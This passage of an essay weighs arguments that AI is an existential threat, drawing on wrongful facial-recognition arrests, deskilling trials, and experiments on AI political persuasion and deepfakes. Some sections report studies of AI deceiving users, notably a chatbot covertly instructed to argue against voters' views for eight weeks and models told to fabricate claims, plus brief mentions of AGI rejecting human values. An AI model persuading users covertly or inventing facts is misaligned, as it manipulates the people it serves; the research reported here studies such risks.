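*AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (OECD, 2025), an incident database entry from January 2025, counted at least eight such arrests in the United States. *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (ACLU, 2026) put the number of known cases at 15 by June 2026. The true number is probably higher, because police often do not have to disclose that they used the software. For the same reason, the increase may partly reflect closer scrutiny by lawyers and journalists.

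The known victims fit Whittaker's claim about who is harmed. Nine of the first ten publicised cases involved Black people, according to Biometric Update's *US law enforcement dispenses ammo to facial recognition critics*. The ACLU of Maryland notes that in repeated tests facial recognition has produced more false matches for people of colour, women, and older and young people.

The harm in these cases also depended on how people used the software. It suggested the wrong person, but officers made the arrests without adequate checks. Looking at Lipps's bank records might have been enough to prevent her six months in jail.

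Wrongful denials of care or benefits are harder to trace, since people may never learn that an algorithm affected the decision. Buolamwini says all the examples of excoding are real, but does not name the patients or tenants. In one well-known benefits case, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud. It used a risk-scoring algorithm to help choose which claims to check. Many families fell deep into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The algorithm was again only part of the cause, since harsh laws and officials' decisions did much of the damage.

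### Whose losses should come first?

The obvious objection is that grave harm to some people does not threaten humanity as a whole. Fifteen wrongful arrests, or even fifteen thousand, would barely affect humanity's long-term potential, so these harms do not make today's AI an existential threat in the strict sense.

Whittaker and Buolamwini can reply that they are arguing about whose losses get priority. Calling a danger "existential" partly implies that it should come before other dangers, and they object to reserving that status for a hypothetical future event. Kamala Harris made a similar appeal in London in November 2023. Some critics consider this use of the word equivocation, but using another word would not settle whose losses should come first.

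Buolamwini argues that existing systems are more dangerous than hypothetical sentient ones "because they are real". But danger depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people would mean eight million deaths on average, even without counting future generations. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price defends the general principle that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it.

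Price's principle is a reason to take extinction seriously, but what to do first also depends on what people know how to fix. A police department can require independent evidence before an arrest, at little cost and with a predictable benefit. Nobody knows how much a particular research grant would reduce the chance of extinction. People also have rights that do not depend on such calculations. Lipps had a right not to spend six months in jail because of an unchecked match, however great the dangers facing humanity.

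Price asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, since good regulation has to deal with both. Many people who worry about present harms would accept this in principle, but they complain that talk of extinction takes attention and money away from the people AI is harming now.

### The distraction argument

This complaint could be correct even if AI never threatened humanity, so it doesn't help show that today's AI is an existential threat. It matters here because it is the main argument that the usual priorities hurt people.

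Alex Hanna, a researcher on AI and labour, and the linguist Emily Bender make this argument in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American. The harms they list are wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers out of wages. They accuse corporate laboratories of drawing regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios instead. Whittaker adds that these scenarios distract people from the fact that a handful of corporations control the technology. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which Price criticises, said that the image of an all-powerful AI helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

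Yet some technology executives make the same complaint about extinction talk. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, told O'Brien that discussing models that might cause an extinction-level event harms practical policy work. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, also wanted the discussion to focus on current problems. At least some people in the industry, then, don't think talk of extinction serves its interests.

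Swoboda and colleagues break the distraction argument into premises. The first is that discussion of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer public debate towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether discussion of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

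Swoboda and colleagues find little support for most of this argument. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains the increase better than fear of extinction does. Executives had influence over policy long before this debate. California's governor signed bills against deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, covered bias, fraud and job losses. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, people concerned about bias may want to spend effort on cleaning training data, which people concerned about extinction may consider ineffective.

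Their examples are good evidence that politicians have not forgotten present harms, but much weaker evidence about whether politicians would have done more if nobody had mentioned extinction. One co-author works at the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in AI development, so not all the authors are neutral observers.

### Experiments on public concern

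The most direct test of the argument so far is a study of public opinion. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 in the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 each in the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third, in June, had 4,800 in the United States.

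They randomly divided participants into groups. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI is capable of causing, how likely various outcomes are in the next ten years, and how significant they would be.

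The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument applies to public concern, the same headlines should also have lowered ratings of immediate harms. Compared with the control group, those ratings changed as follows:

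| Rating of immediate harms | First measured | Repeated in the third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first study) | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second study) | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second study) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi corrected for having tested many hypotheses, which makes chance findings more likely. After the correction, only the +0.18 is statistically significant, and it is in the opposite direction from distraction. The −0.42, the only sign of distraction, narrowly missed significance (adjusted P = 0.051, against the usual cutoff of 0.05), and the larger third study did not reproduce it. In every group of that study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

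This is fairly good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people care less about bias or job losses, at least immediately afterwards. The experiment did not test the effect of reading such headlines for years. Participants could also rate every danger as serious, because a high rating for one did not limit how they rated the others.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) later tested which messages get the public to care about AI policy. Based on a sample of 1,063 people, they report that concern rises when the message is about nearby harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They also say that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. If so, warnings of extinction are unlikely to crowd out the public's other worries about AI, though they may still take up time that campaigners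 could have spent on other work.

### What surveys cannot show about laws and money

Some readers have concluded too much from the experiments. In *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blogger who worries about extinction cites Hoes and Gilardi's result and says the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present problems.

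Buolamwini's claim was about "valuable resources and legislative attention", which are limited. A person can worry about two things at once, but a foundation can't spend the same grant twice, and a committee that holds a hearing on superintelligence has less time for one on tenant screening. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, regulation and the choice of experts.

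To find out whether interest in extinction draws attention and money away from present harms, researchers would need to follow budgets, bills and hearings over several years and estimate what would have happened without the surge of interest in 2023. They would need that estimate because total spending on present harms could rise and still be lower than it would otherwise have been. They might compare countries where extinction received more or less attention, or check whether foundations that began to fund work on it cut their grants for work on discrimination.

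Progress on facial recognition did continue after 2023. Detroit reached a settlement with the ACLU in 2024 over the wrongful arrest of another man, Robert Williams, and the Kentucky ruling followed two years later. But both came from lawsuits, and courts have to deal with the cases people bring. Legislatures and foundations have much more freedom to choose what they work on, so they are more likely to be distracted.

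## The view that AI is weakening abilities that make us human

The people in the wrongful-arrest cases did not choose to have software judge them. Some philosophers worry more about people who use AI willingly and may gradually lose abilities they stop practising, such as making their own judgements.

### Eisikovits on judgement, chance and critical thinking

Nir Eisikovits, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Boston, made this argument in *AI Is an Existential Threat*, a 2023 essay in Scientific American. Eisikovits considers fears of an AI catastrophe overblown, but says that the danger is existential "in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense" because AI can degrade abilities and experiences that people consider essential to being human.

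One of these abilities is judgement. People constantly decide whom to hire, who should get a loan or what to watch, and the more of these decisions they leave to algorithms, the worse they are likely to become at making them. People also value finding a place or an activity by accident, but recommendation systems replace such discoveries with predictions. And if ChatGPT ends writing assignments at universities, teachers lose an important way to teach critical thinking. Humanity would survive these losses but, in Eisikovits's view, would be diminished by them.

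These examples are not equally strong. Few people ever decided who got a loan, so automating that decision takes practice away from hardly anyone but bank staff. If people made fewer chance discoveries, they would lose an experience rather than an ability, and they could get some of it back by browsing in a bookshop. The claim about writing is easier to test, because researchers can compare students who write with and without AI.

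In 2023, Eisikovits reassured readers that AI was far from being able to plan the intermediate steps towards a goal, but AI agents now do this routinely. This weakens the essay's reassurance about catastrophe but strengthens its argument about judgement, since people can now leave an entire project to an agent.

### The existentialist idea that people make themselves

The philosophical sense of "existential" comes from existentialism, a movement that became famous in France around the time of the Second World War. Its best-known principle is that "existence precedes essence". A knife has a purpose before it exists, because someone designs it to cut. Existentialists think that people start with no such purpose or fixed nature, and become who they are through their choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Existentialism* gives Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a coward, who becomes one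 through his own decisions and not because of an unstable childhood. New York Journal of Books' *The AI Mirror* contrasts people with cows, which don't wake up and wonder what kind of cow they can be.

People's bodies, desires and societies limit what they can become, and Sartre emphasised these limits more in his later work. But people can still decide how to respond to their circumstances.

If choosing is how people become who they are, someone who lets a machine choose loses more than a useful skill. But existentialism also suggests an objection. Sartre thought people can't escape their freedom, so a person who always follows a chatbot's advice is still choosing to follow it, and could stop. Sartre and Simone de Beauvoir would probably have called this "bad faith", which includes denying that one is free to change one's situation. Existentialists made similar complaints about people who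 followed the crowd long before chatbots existed.

### Vallor's mirror

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, develops the existentialist argument in *The AI Mirror* (2024). She borrows the word "autofabrication", meaning the task of making ourselves, from the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset. In a review of the book, Furlanis explains that Vallor sees the existential threat as a gradual loss of what makes people human, including their ability to determine their own lives, rather than as mass extinction.

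The mirror in the title is a metaphor for how AI models work. They learn from records of what people have said and done, so Vallor thinks they reflect the past. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The AI Mirror* quotes a comparison between relying on AI to decide what to do next and climbing an unfamiliar mountain while looking into a mirror that points backwards.

Vallor is especially worried about "moral deskilling". She argues that people become fair or courageous through practice, and that they will get less of it if automated systems do much of their moral and political reasoning. According to *Seeing AI Seeing Ourselves*, a review in Comment that quotes the book at length, she says that business leaders who warn of existential risk "profoundly misunderstand the risk AI poses to humanity".

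AI may also change how people see themselves. In 2023 Vallor asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio why he called AI "superhuman" when it lacked consciousness and empathy. Bengio asked in reply whether she didn't think her own brain was a machine. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), Vallor says it is conceivable that brains compute, though she considers computational theories of the mind mistaken or incomplete. She objects mainly to treating people as nothing more than machines for completing tasks. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence by its performance at "economically valuable work", and Vallor thinks such definitions lead people to overlook everything they do that has no market price.

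This second argument does not depend on anyone losing a skill. A person could remain an excellent writer and still come to think of writing as merely predicting the next word. The argument is therefore hard to test, and Vallor supports it mostly with anecdotes about what people say at lectures and online.

Comment's reviewer agrees with much of Vallor's diagnosis but finds her account of human nature unclear. Vallor describes people as beings who make themselves, but she also draws on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who emphasises their dependence on one another. The reviewer would prefer a religious account. A secular one might also work, but the criticism is fair, because it's hard to say whether AI threatens people's humanity without a settled idea of what humanity is. Vallor also says that AI can devalue humanity only because people had already devalued it, which makes AI more a contributor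 to the problem than its origin.

### "Existentialist risk"

The philosophers Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen use a similar phrase, "existentialist risk", for a different danger, which concerns the freedom of machines. They argue that developers could not give an artificial general intelligence human values and be sure it would keep them, because the intelligence it would need to be general would also make it free to reject those values. In *Existentialist Risk*, a 2024 podcast episode with the two philosophers, Blackman says they conclude that aligning such a system is impossible.

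Tubert and Tiehen apply to a future AI what Sartre said about people. If they are right, developers have a serious problem, but that is not a reason to think today's AI is weakening human abilities.

### Evidence on medicine, programming and writing

The most discussed evidence from ordinary work comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at several centres before and after AI assistance became routine there. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations done without AI before the change and 22.4% after it.

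A drop of six percentage points would matter to patients, but the study cannot show that AI caused it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews the objections. Only 19 doctors took part, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas doctors find. The study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, when they do much of the looking. Neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which would be surprising if the doctors had become less skilled.

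Randomised experiments can separate the effect of AI from other changes. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had participants work with an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code, and randomly gave some of them access to AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that those with access later showed less mastery of the library. The paper also describes a trial in high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues (2025). Students with unrestricted AI did better during practice, but worse than students without AI when they later worked alone. A version that guided students instead of simply answering largely prevented the harm.

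*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 585 people solved fraction problems, about half of them with AI at first. After the AI was removed, the people who had used it solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for the others. The difference is statistically significant but small, at less than a fifth of one problem per person (d = −0.20, or a fifth of a standard deviation). The experiment repeated an earlier one in which the two groups may have differed in skill from the start.

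Results for writing and study are more mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) brings together several trials that randomly assigned access to an AI assistant:

- Fan and colleagues (2025) had 117 participants. Those with ChatGPT wrote better essays but monitored their own work less. The researchers found no detectable difference in how much the groups learned, or in their motivation.
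- Barcaui (2025) gave 120 people a surprise test 45 days after they had studied. Those who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored eleven percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way.
- Contractor and Reyes (2026) found a gain. Among 211 people in a supervised trial, access to an assistant raised later test scores without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant ahead of about 61% of the comparison group. Most of the gain was still there a week later.

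Another randomised experiment, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), found no sign that people did worse after losing access to AI. Participants with less education did modestly better on follow-up questions about the task. But they answered the questions straight afterwards, so the experiment does not show whether anyone had gained a lasting skill.

The way people use AI may explain some of these differences. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, the gains were concentrated among people who asked the assistant to explain concepts, while people who had it generate text lost their gains when they could no longer use it. In the research on fractions, the harm was mostly among those who asked for solutions instead of hints. These comparisons are only suggestive, since people who ask for explanations may already be more eager to learn. *How AI Assistance Affects Human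 Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, has the same problem. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, but weaker solvers may have asked for help more often.

Designers can reduce the harm by making AI give answers less readily. But *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that such assistants have so far prevented loss of skill without making people better than those who work without AI.

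Together, the trials are fairly good evidence that people learn less from a task when AI does the thinking for them, but much weaker evidence that AI destroys skills people already have. Only the colonoscopy study directly concerns experts who may have lost an established skill, and it is also the only one that lacked random assignment.

### From weaker skills to a threat to humanity

Solving fewer fraction problems does not make someone worse at choosing a career or deciding whom to trust. Eisikovits and Vallor's claims depend on a general loss of judgement, but these trials mostly measured narrower abilities. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a more relevant study, which tested how accurately people assessed claims over several weeks. People were more accurate with AI's help, but their accuracy on new items just after using it declined over time. Assessing claims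 is still only one kind of judgement, and it is very different from moral character.

The loss would also have to last. Most of the trials tested people within minutes or days, and the longest gap was 45 days. Nobody knows whether a poor result after one session with a chatbot predicts how a person will do after using one for twenty years. People might get steadily worse, or they might notice the problem and practise more. The logic-puzzle study gives some reason to doubt that they would notice, since participants' scores with AI overstated how well they would do alone.

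It is also hard to say which abilities make people human. Most people in history could not read, let alone write an essay, yet they were fully human, so writing essays cannot be essential to being human, however valuable it is. Judgement is a better candidate, because people in every society have to decide how to live, but it is also the ability with the least evidence of decline.

### Writing, calculators and AI

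People have had similar fears about older tools. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which a king warns that writing will make people forgetful. Many people probably did become worse at memorising long poems once they could write them down, but writing also made science and law possible on a much larger scale. Calculators spared people much arithmetic without making them unable to think about numbers. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* points out that meta-analyses, which combine many studies, mostly count against the expectation that technology makes people less skilled.

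Lost practices can also return. Vallor herself cites the philosopher Albert Borgmann, who observed that cooking became a cherished creative activity again after the microwave oven made it unnecessary. She hopes AI might similarly remind people what they value about their own intelligence.

The main reply is that AI takes over judgement itself. Someone with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate and whether the answer makes sense. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to end a marriage may let it decide which considerations matter and what follows from them. The chatbot's answer also draws on what people have said and done before. As Lee (2025) explains in a review of *The AI Mirror*, Vallor thinks the real danger is mistaking such projections of the past for legitimate accounts of what people could become.

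This differs from using a calculator, but people have always handed over some of their judgement to priests, parents, astrologers and advice columnists. AI is cheaper, always available and gives advice on almost anything, so people may rely on it far more. That would make the comparison with earlier advisers less reassuring, but it wouldn't show that the result will be worse. Advice can also improve judgement, as it apparently did for the people who asked for explanations.

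### When lost judgement would be existential in the strict sense

Eisikovits expects humanity to survive these losses and does not say they would ruin its long-term prospects. An impoverished way of living could be very bad without being an existential catastrophe as Bostrom and Ord define it.

A more extreme loss could count as an existential threat. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out an argument about future power-seeking systems, and one of its premises is that permanent human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. This premise could be true however people lost control. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, likewise classes a widespread loss of human autonomy as an existential threat.

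In one hypothetical case, people everywhere let AI systems decide on laws, investments and children's education until nobody can tell whether the decisions are good. People might still vote and be able to switch the systems off, but they would no longer know when they should. They would keep their power but lose the ability to use it well, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario people lose power because institutions stop needing them.

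To meet the strict definition, the loss would have to affect nearly everyone, since even a small group that could still judge for itself might teach others. People would also have to lose the ability to recognise and correct serious mistakes, so that humanity lost most of its potential and not just some of its skills. Finally, something would have to stop later generations from relearning these skills. That condition is hard to meet, because every child already has to learn them from scratch. It might be met if people depended so heavily on AI's decisions that they could not go without them long enough to relearn how to decide.

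A smaller loss could still be an existential risk factor. For example, leaders used to following automated advice might handle a nuclear crisis badly. To find out how likely that is, researchers would have to test how officials who have used AI for years make decisions under pressure, rather than test students on fractions.

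## The view that AI threatens shared truth and democracy

In 2023 several well-known writers warned that AI able to write, persuade and pass for human would leave societies unable to agree on basic facts. They said this could cause civilisation to collapse, even without superintelligence.

### Language as civilisation's operating system

The historian Yuval Noah Harari (2023) argued in *Watch out humans — AI has hacked the operating system of civilisation* that AI had "hacked the operating system of our civilisation" because it could generate and manipulate language. People had previously feared machines that would kill, enslave or replace them by physical means. Laws, nations and religions rely on language much as a computer's programs rely on its operating system. A border, for example, means nothing unless people have told each other where it runs. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *Harari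 and the Danger of Artificial Intelligence*, Harari asked readers to imagine AI mass-producing fake news in the 2024 American presidential race, and scriptures for new cults.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a related argument in The Atlantic in May 2023, in an essay that Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes at length. He called AI systems that pass for human "counterfeit people" and expected them to damage trust between humans, much as counterfeit money makes people stop trusting genuine notes. He argued that democracy depends on informed consent, and that voters constantly distracted and frightened by machines might consent to their own subjugation or stop paying attention altogether. He wanted to outlaw counterfeit people and to require watermarks like the patterns that protect banknotes. The philosopher Eric Schliesser called the essay alarmist in *Counterfeit digital persons* (2023).

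Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, technology critics known for the documentary *The Social Dilemma*, gave a talk called "The AI Dilemma" in March 2023. They were worried about what existing models could do, and said they were not there to discuss a takeover by machines smarter than people. For example, models could imitate anyone's voice from three seconds of audio, which would defeat any check that relies on how a person looks or sounds. They predicted that 2024 would be "the last human election". People would still run for office, they said, but whoever had the most computing power would win.

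Nafeez Ahmed, in *AI doomers are wrong. The 'existential threat' is about who controls information*, explains most explicitly how bad information could lead to collapse. He thinks superintelligence is a myth, but that AI still poses an existential risk because it could distort how people make sense of the world just as ecological, energy and economic crises arrive together.

The arguments for this view are stronger together. Courts, elections and science rely on recordings, documents and witnesses to settle disputes. This has worked partly because convincing forgeries were hard to make, and AI makes them easy. Forgeries can do harm even if nobody believes them, because people who can't tell which evidence to trust may fall back on whatever their own side says. A society might then face a pandemic or a nuclear crisis without agreeing on the facts.

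Most of these writers have since broadened their warnings. By September 2023, Harari was describing AI as an alien threat that could wipe humanity out (Taylor, 2023, *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat*). Harris said on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that his turn from social media to AI began in January 2023, when people inside AI laboratories called him and Raskin. In an interview published by The Singju Post (2026), Harris discussed existential risks from the race between AI companies. In a conversation published by their organisation, the Center for Humane Technology, Raskin said that AI would matter much more to humanity than nuclear weapons did. Dennett died in April 2024.

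Ahmed's essay underestimated how much AI would improve. He wrote that the technology behind chatbots was already peaking and that OpenAI was not working on a fifth generation of its GPT models, which the company released in 2025. But his fear about information depended only on the AI of 2023, so better models make it more plausible.

### Persuasion at scale

Experiments leave little doubt that AI can change people's political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talk for an average of nine minutes to one of 19 models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Compared with a control group, participants moved towards the model's position by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale on average across conditions, and by an estimated 15.9 points with the most persuasive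 combination of methods. In a follow-up with one model, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30% of the checkable claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But lying did not seem to help, because a model told to fabricate information was no more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point.

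Harris and Raskin imagined a system called "AlphaPersuade", which would practise persuasion against itself until it was better than any human. Hackenburg and colleagues tried a more modest method, training a model to predict which of at least twelve possible replies would most change a person's mind, then sending that reply. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of openly available models but only about 0.6 to that of commercial ones.

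AI is already more persuasive than skilled people in text chats. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI changed opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did. The debaters, who included four world champions, had researched their topics and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. When the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as a person, its lead over debaters who had practised against it disappeared. This suggests that its advantage came mostly from saying more in the same time, rather than from any special power over people's minds.

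Two studies also found chatbots more persuasive than campaign advertising. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that chatbots raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots arguing for real candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections had larger effects than video adverts typically do.

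People may act on these conversations too. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which conversations with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so the AI mobilised sympathisers more than it converted opponents.

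Nearly all of these participants were taking paid surveys. Those in Lin and colleagues' experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Harris and Raskin instead feared AI that forms a relationship with people and slowly steers them.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this more directly during the 2026 midterm campaign. They built a chatbot, which 3,160 registered voters in three American states used for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version with a hidden instruction to argue against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic came up naturally. The others kept the ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

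| Change compared with no persuasion | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to basic income | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Impression that the chatbot was trying to persuade | 0.13 standard deviations | 1.55 standard deviations |

The effect of hidden persuasion on attitudes was barely distinguishable from zero. One reason is that the chatbot rarely mentioned basic income. The topic came up in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the hidden-persuasion group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about economics. But more exposure might not have changed attitudes much more. The third of participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations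 as the third with the fewest, and were no more persuaded. Participants also noticed a bias and became less willing to keep using the chatbot.

Elections come up in ordinary use even less often than money and work. Velez and colleagues cite figures from the AI company Anthropic for one week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude were about elections or voting.

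The experiment covered one issue for eight weeks. The researchers only gave the chatbot instructions, whereas a determined company could train a model to persuade. Even a one-point shift could decide a close election. Still, this is the best evidence so far on how AI persuades people in everyday use, and it makes the prediction that computing power would decide elections look badly exaggerated.

Persuasive AI can also help people agree on facts. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. The effect on shared truth therefore depends heavily on who controls the chatbots and what they want people to believe.

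### Fakes that discredit the truth

Fakes can do harm even if they fool nobody. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as fake. Researchers call this the "liar's dividend". In *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, Walker (2026) reported that experts were similarly worried before the midterms that voters would start to doubt what was real.

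Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the idea in *The Liar's Dividend* through five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who dismissed a true scandal as misinformation won back some support if people had read about the scandal, but not if they had seen it on video. The researchers collected their data before realistic AI video was widely available, so these denials may now work against video too.

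Many people expected the 2024 presidential race to be the "first AI election", according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes, or realistic AI fakes, from that year's elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of the cases, and concluded that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Their study did not measure what voters believed. Its sample came from a list that journalists had compiled, so it would have missed fakes that circulated only in private messages.

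Some researchers had predicted a smaller danger than people feared. In *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that false stories were already plentiful and that their influence depends more on how many people want to read them than on how many exist, so adding more would make little difference if nobody read them. Most of the research they drew on was about the internet before generative AI. The writer Timandra Harkness (2023) argued that false material has had little effect on elections, and that distrust of the media has deeper causes than technology.

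Walker reported that AI-generated campaign adverts were spreading in the months before the November 2026 midterms. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Abdiaziz Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that OpenAI had stopped. Its operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, some of which published them.

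Ahmed's colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August. The chatbots consistently rejected conspiracy theories about elections, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves. People who use a chatbot to check a suspicious video may get a wrong answer. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), the center's Larry Norden says that misinformation has increasingly led to threats of violence against election officials, and that AI is part of the problem.

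These reports are good evidence that people use AI to make false content and that some of it causes harm. But they do not measure how this content affects voters, and an advert made with AI may be honest. To find out whether fakes are destroying shared truth, researchers would need to measure whether people reject genuine evidence more often than before.

### Feeds that reward anger

Harris and Raskin called social media humanity's "first contact" with AI. They said that simple systems designed to keep people scrolling were enough to cause polarisation and a breakdown of democracy. Researchers have tested the effect by changing what real users see.

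The largest experiments took place around the 2020 American election, with Meta's cooperation. Guess and colleagues (2023) studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users for three months, giving some of them a feed that showed the newest posts first instead of posts selected by an algorithm. These users spent less time on the sites, but the researchers found no significant change in polarisation. Nyhan and colleagues (2023) reduced the content that another 23,000 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, and also found no measurable effect on political attitudes. Critics noted that Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the algorithmic feed may have been less harmful than usual.

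Piccardi and colleagues (2025) targeted hostile content more precisely, using a browser extension to reorder the posts that 1,256 people saw on X during the 2024 campaign. For ten days, some participants saw fewer posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic actions, and others saw more. Those who saw fewer became about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more became about two points colder.

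These results can all be right. A feed that puts the newest posts first still contains plenty of anger, so switching to it may not help, whereas removing the angriest posts does help a little. None of the experiments shows feeds severely dividing a country. However, they changed the feeds of only a tiny share of users, while politicians and journalists behaved as before. If politicians have learned from feeds that insults win attention, the consequences affected the control groups too, and comparing them with the other users in the experiments would not detect this.

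### From a weaker democracy to a threatened civilisation

The evidence on persuasion, fake content and social media feeds concerns democracies where public debate gets somewhat worse. This might be "existential for democracy", in Kamala Harris's phrase, but showing that it threatens civilisation would take a further argument, because civilisation is thousands of years older than modern democracy and many countries have lost democratic government and later regained it.

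The usual argument is that societies survive disasters by cooperating, and people can't cooperate against a danger if they disagree about whether it exists. If AI makes such disagreement more common, it would be a risk factor, as in Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram.

COVID-19 provides the best evidence for this. Wallace and colleagues (2023) found that after all adults in Florida and Ohio could get a vaccine, the excess death rate there was 43% higher among registered Republicans than among registered Democrats. The researchers did not know who had been vaccinated, but the gap was largest in counties with lower vaccination rates. False claims probably contributed to such differences. In an experiment with 8,000 people in Britain and the United States, Loomba and colleagues (2021) found that reading misinformation about vaccines reduced the share who would definitely accept one by about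 six percentage points. Bollyky and colleagues (2022) compared 177 countries and found fewer infections where people trusted their governments and each other more, though such a comparison cannot show that trust was the cause.

So disagreement about facts can cost many lives. But the United States did not come close to collapse, and this disagreement arose before ChatGPT existed. It is unclear whether people would disagree as much in a worse pandemic. A disease that killed a third of the people it infected would be far harder to dismiss as a hoax, so people might agree much sooner. But if the disease spread fast, action might be needed before most people had seen anyone die of it, when they would have to trust what others told them.

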